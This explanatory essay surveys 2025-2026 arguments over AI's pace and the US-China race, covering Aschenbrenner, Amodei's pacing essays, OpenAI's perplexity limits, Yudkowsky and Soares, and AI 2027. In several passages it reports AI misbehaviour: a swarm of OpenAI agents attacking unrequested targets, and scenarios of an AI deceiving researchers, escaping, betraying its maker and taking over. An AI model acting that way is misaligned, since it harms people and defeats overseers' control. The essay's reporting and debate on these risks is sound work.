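Aschenbrenner wrote his essay mainly for governments and investors. Fortune (2025) compares it to the "Long Telegram" of 1946, in which the diplomat George Kennan warned Washington about the Soviet Union. Founders, investors, policymakers and national security officials passed the essay around, and Ivanka Trump praised it on social media. These are anecdotes, and there appears to be no count of the officials who read it or the decisions it changed.

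Its effect on investors is easier to see. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund at the same time, and by October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. When DeepSeek's R1 frightened investors, the fund bought shares that others were selling.

A New Yorker article quoted by Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, credits him with predicting the scale of spending on AI infrastructure, Chinese spying on AI companies and the troubles of traditional software firms. But his case for a race depends on his forecasts of AGI and a government project to build it, which are not due until 2027 or 2028. He has not become more cautious. In a letter to investors in November 2026, he predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*.

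The same letter reported that the fund had lost 65% in the third quarter, after bets with borrowed money went wrong, though it was still up 88.5% for the year. Returns like these are a poor test of his views on AI, because an investor can be right about the technology and still nearly ruin a fund by borrowing too much.

Some readers disliked Aschenbrenner's claim that only "a few hundred people" could see what was coming, because it sounds like secret knowledge and gives skeptics an excuse to stop reading. A more serious objection came from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner. He told Fortune that people who want to accelerate at all costs would use the essay even if Aschenbrenner disagreed with them. Aschenbrenner himself had warned that controlling superintelligence was an unsolved problem and that failure could be catastrophic.

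A year later, the US government adopted the language of a race in its AI policy. President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in his foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan contains more than 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. AFP's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* (2025) describes it as an "aggressive, low-regulation strategy" that sidelines environmental effects.

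The plan's opening lines, which Asia Times quotes, compare AI with the space race to convey what is at stake. The comparison doesn't indicate how fast AI is improving. The argument for more data centers and exports would be much the same if AI improved slowly, so a voter could support the whole plan and still underestimate AI's pace.

The plan instructs federal agencies, so it could have an effect without persuading voters. The administration has since added some safety measures, most of them voluntary. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed an accord whose standards include independent audits and protections against AI getting into systems it shouldn't, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed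 up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House also set up a hotline with China for AI incidents, but within days of the accord Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports.

### The case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for progressively more in four essays in 2026. The first, "The Adolescence of Technology", was a warning published in January. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, considered it a must-read more for its remedies than its warnings.

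In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei wrote that AI could hardly program four years earlier but now produced most of the leading AI companies' code, while Congress can take several years to pass a law. He proposed mandatory tests for the most powerful models, with a power to block unsafe ones, as regulators can ground an airplane.

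Unlike a growth chart, the comparison with Treebeard explains why a legislator should act before the danger is obvious. If a law takes three years from the start of drafting to taking effect, and AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, the horizon will become about 35 times as long in that period.

In September, Amodei asked companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

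He also says he did not support a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying them to prevent such behavior would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he thinks extra time is more useful now.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. The law would also limit how fast AI may improve itself and pace the development of the most advanced models. Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls this delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more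 than a few months apart (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

The essays address legislators and rival companies more than voters. Their effect is hard to separate from the effect of events. Amodei notes that the White House accord recommended evaluators similar to those he had proposed weeks earlier. But the Hugging Face incident had alarmed officials before his September essay appeared, and they may have reached the same idea without him.

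Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of safety work would greatly reduce the risk, but he also says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown of a year or two would use up the whole American lead unless China slowed down too or fell further behind. He proposes to seek both, through talks with China and strict limits on chip exports, although the limits may make China less willing to talk.

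Writing for the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, so an international agreement is probably essential (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group's forecasters estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The estimate is plausible, since Anthropic continued smaller-scale research and its rivals did not stop.

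Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters because Amodei's case against stopping AI development entirely rests partly on the claim that companies can build AI safely.

OpenAI made its own proposal on the day Amodei published his second essay on pacing. Its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring this with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,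 its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as though it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better.

Companies can easily calculate perplexity and compare it over time, but most voters wouldn't know what it means. AI already predicts text better than people do, so the companies would have to agree on how much better to let it get. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of text.

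### The case for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, they argue that companies cannot choose exactly which goals an AI will have, because they train it rather than design it. They say a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would pursue its own goals, and people would not survive. They call for a treaty barring anyone from running more than a handful of top AI chips without international monitoring.

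They write for general readers, using parables and a long story about an AI that escapes from its maker. They do not say when superintelligence will arrive, because they consider the outcome much easier to predict than the date. A reader could therefore accept their whole argument and learn little about how fast AI is improving.

The book reached the New York Times bestseller list, but no experiment appears to have tested how it affects readers' views. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, Americans ranked extinction as the theme least likely to make them act. A whole book may be more effective than a sentence, at least among people willing to read a book.

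Critics object that the argument relies heavily on analogies, especially with evolution, which shaped people to have children but produced people who use birth control. The Hugging Face incident gives each side some support. OpenAI's agents pursued goals that nobody had set them, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but people found out before the agents caused serious harm.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Its force comes from the range of people who signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people signed within weeks.

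The condition of scientific agreement is hard to meet because the ban would prevent researchers from building a system to test. Supporters could reply that regulators face a milder version of this problem with nuclear reactors, which engineers must show to be safe on paper before construction starts. But engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands advanced AI, so in practice the ban could last for decades. Some signatories would welcome that, but others may have thought they were asking for a short delay.

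### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Lifland and three others. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it builds increasingly capable AI systems. The story moves forward several months at a time at first, then month by month.

The scenario measures acceleration with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain's researchers find better methods three times as fast as they would without AI's help. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and 10 by the middle of that year. The multiplier reaches 50, or about a year of progress every week, in September 2027, when OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms every human AI researcher.

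This format may help people judge accelerating growth, much as writing down the intermediate steps did in Lammers and colleagues' coronavirus experiment. The scenario describes what OpenBrain's staff, the White House and the Chinese government do as a tenfold speed-up grows into a fiftyfold one, which a reader might dismiss if it were stated in a single sentence. China steals one of OpenBrain's models, and fear of losing the lead makes American officials reluctant to slow down even after researchers find signs that the newest AI is deceiving them. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone, and another in which OpenBrain slows down and people keep control.

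The story's details make it vivid but less likely to come true exactly as written. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. People nonetheless often judge a detailed story more probable than a vague one. The writers presented their scenario as one possible path, but someone who hears about it from a friend may think it predicts what will happen and when.

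Some of its forecasts can now be compared with events:

| Date in the scenario | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | About 75% in August 2025 |
| End of 2025 | Time horizon of four hours at 80% success | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| 2026 | The stock market rises 30%, led by AI | AI shares fell sharply in autumn |
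| Late 2026 | AI doubles the pace at which the leading company improves its methods | METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before |
| February 2027 | China steals OpenBrain's best model | Not yet due |

AI progressed more slowly in 2025 than *AI 2027* forecast. The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was about 64% when the scenario came out, and by August it had risen only about half as much as forecast. When the scenario's writers graded their predictions for 2025, they put measurable progress at about 65% of the forecast pace. At that rate, AI that writes code better than any person, which the scenario expects in March 2027, would arrive about a year late.

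By late 2026, the gap had narrowed, and METR's estimate for Anthropic resembles what the scenario describes, but the two measure different things. METR estimated how fast models are improving overall compared with an earlier period. The scenario's multiplier covers only progress from better methods and compares it with progress without AI's help.

The scenario also did not foresee anything like the Hugging Face incident in 2026. The AI that eventually betrays OpenBrain is far more capable and careful than the agents in that incident.

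Critics have paid most attention to the forecasting model behind the story. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes five months, the next takes 4.5 months and the one after that about four. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

5 + 5(0.9) + 5(0.9)² + … = 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months

The horizon becomes infinite in a little over four years, whether it starts at a minute or a day. The blogger titotal objected in June 2025 that this assumption largely determined the result and had little evidence behind it. The writers replied that they had reason to expect later doublings to be easier, because someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills for a two-year one. They also corrected errors in the model and later replaced it.

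Kokotajlo and his co-authors have revised their dates in both directions. When AI 2027 appeared, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was already 2028, and in late 2025 he moved it to about 2030. In spring 2026, the group moved its forecasts earlier again as coding agents improved.

They have also become more direct about what they want. *AI 2027* was a forecast and did not recommend either of its endings. Lifland now says the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he says, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

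Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, and a video retelling by the nonprofit 80,000 Hours has had millions of views. But reading the scenario may change little. Vance had warned against "excessive regulation" in Paris that February, and the administration published its plan for winning the race two months after he mentioned the scenario.

### Does talk of a race create one?

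Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that companies and politicians use the contest with China to oppose safety rules. In its submission to the government on AI policy, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". That year, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws said the United States would lose to China without it, but Congress did not pass the ban.

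Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first, and asks whether fewer rules would serve it. Fewer rules would help only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down, and the extra speed is worth more than the safety given up for it. He disputes all three. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that gives up safety for a lead may soon lose the lead too. His evidence that rules don't slow companies is weaker, because much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation. A factory that must cut pollution may find a cheaper process, but if a model must be tested for two months before release, the company has to wait those two months.

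Talk of a race could also bring one about, even if neither side wanted it at the start. Suppose Chinese officials care mostly about using AI in factories. They read that Washington intends to dominate the technology, and they see it restrict chip exports. To avoid depending on a hostile country, they spend more on chips and frontier models. American officials take this as proof that China was racing all along, and spend more too.

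In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that this process is still avoidable because China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". In the United States, by contrast, a commission created by Congress recommended a program like the Manhattan Project in 2024 to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country that starts a race may lose it, provoke a war with a rival that fears falling behind, or lose control of the AI. Nobody can count AI capability as they can count missiles, so both sides may think they would win a war, which increases the danger of one.

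In the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the China analyst Paul Triolo criticizes the belief that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins everything. The argument for racing depends heavily on this belief, because almost any risk seems worth taking to avoid a permanent loss. Very few risks would seem worth taking if coming second only meant buying a slightly worse product for a year.

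The reply to these critics is that China's abilities are real, whatever words Americans use. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI built models close to the best American ones, and a government can change its intentions faster than another country can catch up. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries will shape the rules for AI. The company says democracies have a large lead in computing power and should not make it easier for China to catch up.

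This is a good reason to protect American models from theft, and perhaps to restrict chip exports. It is a weaker reason to drop safety tests, since a model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous whichever country built it. We also can't infer China's aims from its abilities. A country can build excellent models to sell them, and the critics mainly argue that Washington's behavior may influence what Beijing decides to do with its models.

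Many people who want to slow AI development also talk about a race. The Decoder finds Cold War logic in Amodei's June essay, because he wants a coalition of democracies to share supply chains and deny them to adversaries. *AI 2027* presents its race as a warning, but a reader may remember mainly that China steals the model. Nobody knows how much this language affects voters, because there has been no proper experiment on race framing. Its influence on officials is easier to trace, because they use it in the titles of their plans.

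### Whether company leaders are serving themselves

Whenever Amodei publishes a warning, critics suspect that he is protecting his company's position or trying to slow its competitors. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha describes this reaction and rejects it, and thinks Amodei feels obliged to report what he believes is coming. Amodei writes that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of hype and "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself.

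Besides attracting investors, a warning can lead to rules that favor large companies, which can afford audits that would ruin a small one. And if every company slows down equally, the leading company keeps its lead.

But the leaders who want fewer rules would profit from looser regulation, so self-interest can't show which side is right. Aschenbrenner's investors benefit if others come to share his view of AI. A friend of his, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, told Fortune that the fund shows he is backing his views with his money. Both can be true, since people often invest in what they believe and then want others to believe it too. People with different messages can also share interests. Aschenbrenner's fund is betting on Anthropic, and his wife is Amodei's chief of staff, yet he became famous for urging the country to win the race, while Amodei now wants the country to slow down.

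A leader's sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than his writing. By delaying, Anthropic lost time against rivals only a few months behind, and its embedded evaluators can publish findings that embarrass it. However, only the company knows whether it would have been ready to train the model in November anyway. OpenAI would give up little under its proposed limits until other companies agree to them.

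A leader's sincerity doesn't determine whether his claims are correct. Outsiders can rely on METR's assessment instead of Amodei's word for the claim that AI is speeding up, though METR depended on Anthropic for the data. There is no comparable check on his fear that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year.

### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their critics also tried to influence who writes the rules. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others funded Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that prefers one light national framework to separate state laws. Meta set up its own groups for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards and is unrelated to the London pollster Public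 First.

Much of this advertising was not about AI. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, but its ads attacked him over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Ads for candidates the group supported often praised their loyalty to Trump or their opposition to him, depending on the district. This makes sense if AI ranks near the bottom of voters' concerns, as polls suggest, but voters could see dozens of ads paid for by the AI industry without learning anything about AI.

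The results are therefore weak evidence of what voters think of AI. Someone who voted against Bores because of Palantir was not voting for lighter regulation. Each side supported both Democrats and Republicans, so the parties' overall results don't show which side won the argument over AI either.

A group's record of wins is not much better evidence, because groups like to support probable winners. A group that backs 20 candidates who each already have an 85% chance of winning can expect 17 victories even if its ads persuade nobody. To measure the ads' effect, it would have to run them in some of several similar districts, chosen at random, and compare the results. Campaigns rarely do this because they want to spend their money where it is most likely to change the result.

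The spending may affect legislators more than voters. A member of Congress who saw the industry spend millions against Bores may hesitate to sponsor a similar bill, even if the ads changed few votes. Donations to the other side could reassure her, but neither effect would appear in the election results.

### Views, sales and signatures

Campaigners tend to report their reach because it is easy to count. But a video site may count a view after a few seconds and count the same person several times. A bookshop counts a sale whether or not the buyer opens the book. Even a book that sells 200,000 copies in the United States reaches fewer than one adult in a thousand, and many of its readers probably agreed with it already.

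Suppose Dana, the Ohio bookkeeper, watches the video about *AI 2027*. She comes away with a much better idea of how fast AI could improve if it helps with its own development, but she misses that the story is fiction and believes Chinese spies have already stolen an American company's best model. She then signs the Statement on Superintelligence, mainly because she dislikes the data center near her house. The campaigners can count one view and one signature, but they can't tell from either that she now understands AI's pace better and the contest with China worse.

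Signatures show how many people will support a demand in public. A politician deciding whether to back a ban may care more about that than about whether the signatories could explain a time horizon. But the demand for a ban, like ControlAI's statement for lawmakers, includes no date, so signatures don't show when people expect superintelligence.

To test whether an appeal improves understanding, researchers could ask several thousand people to forecast the time horizon for each of the next three years and to name the country with the strongest models. They would then give random groups *AI 2027*, a chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, one of Amodei's essays or an article on another subject, and repeat the questions a month later. An appeal that worked would make people's answers about the present and their forecasts more accurate. Higher forecasts alone would not show better understanding,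 because a frightening story can make people expect more than will happen.
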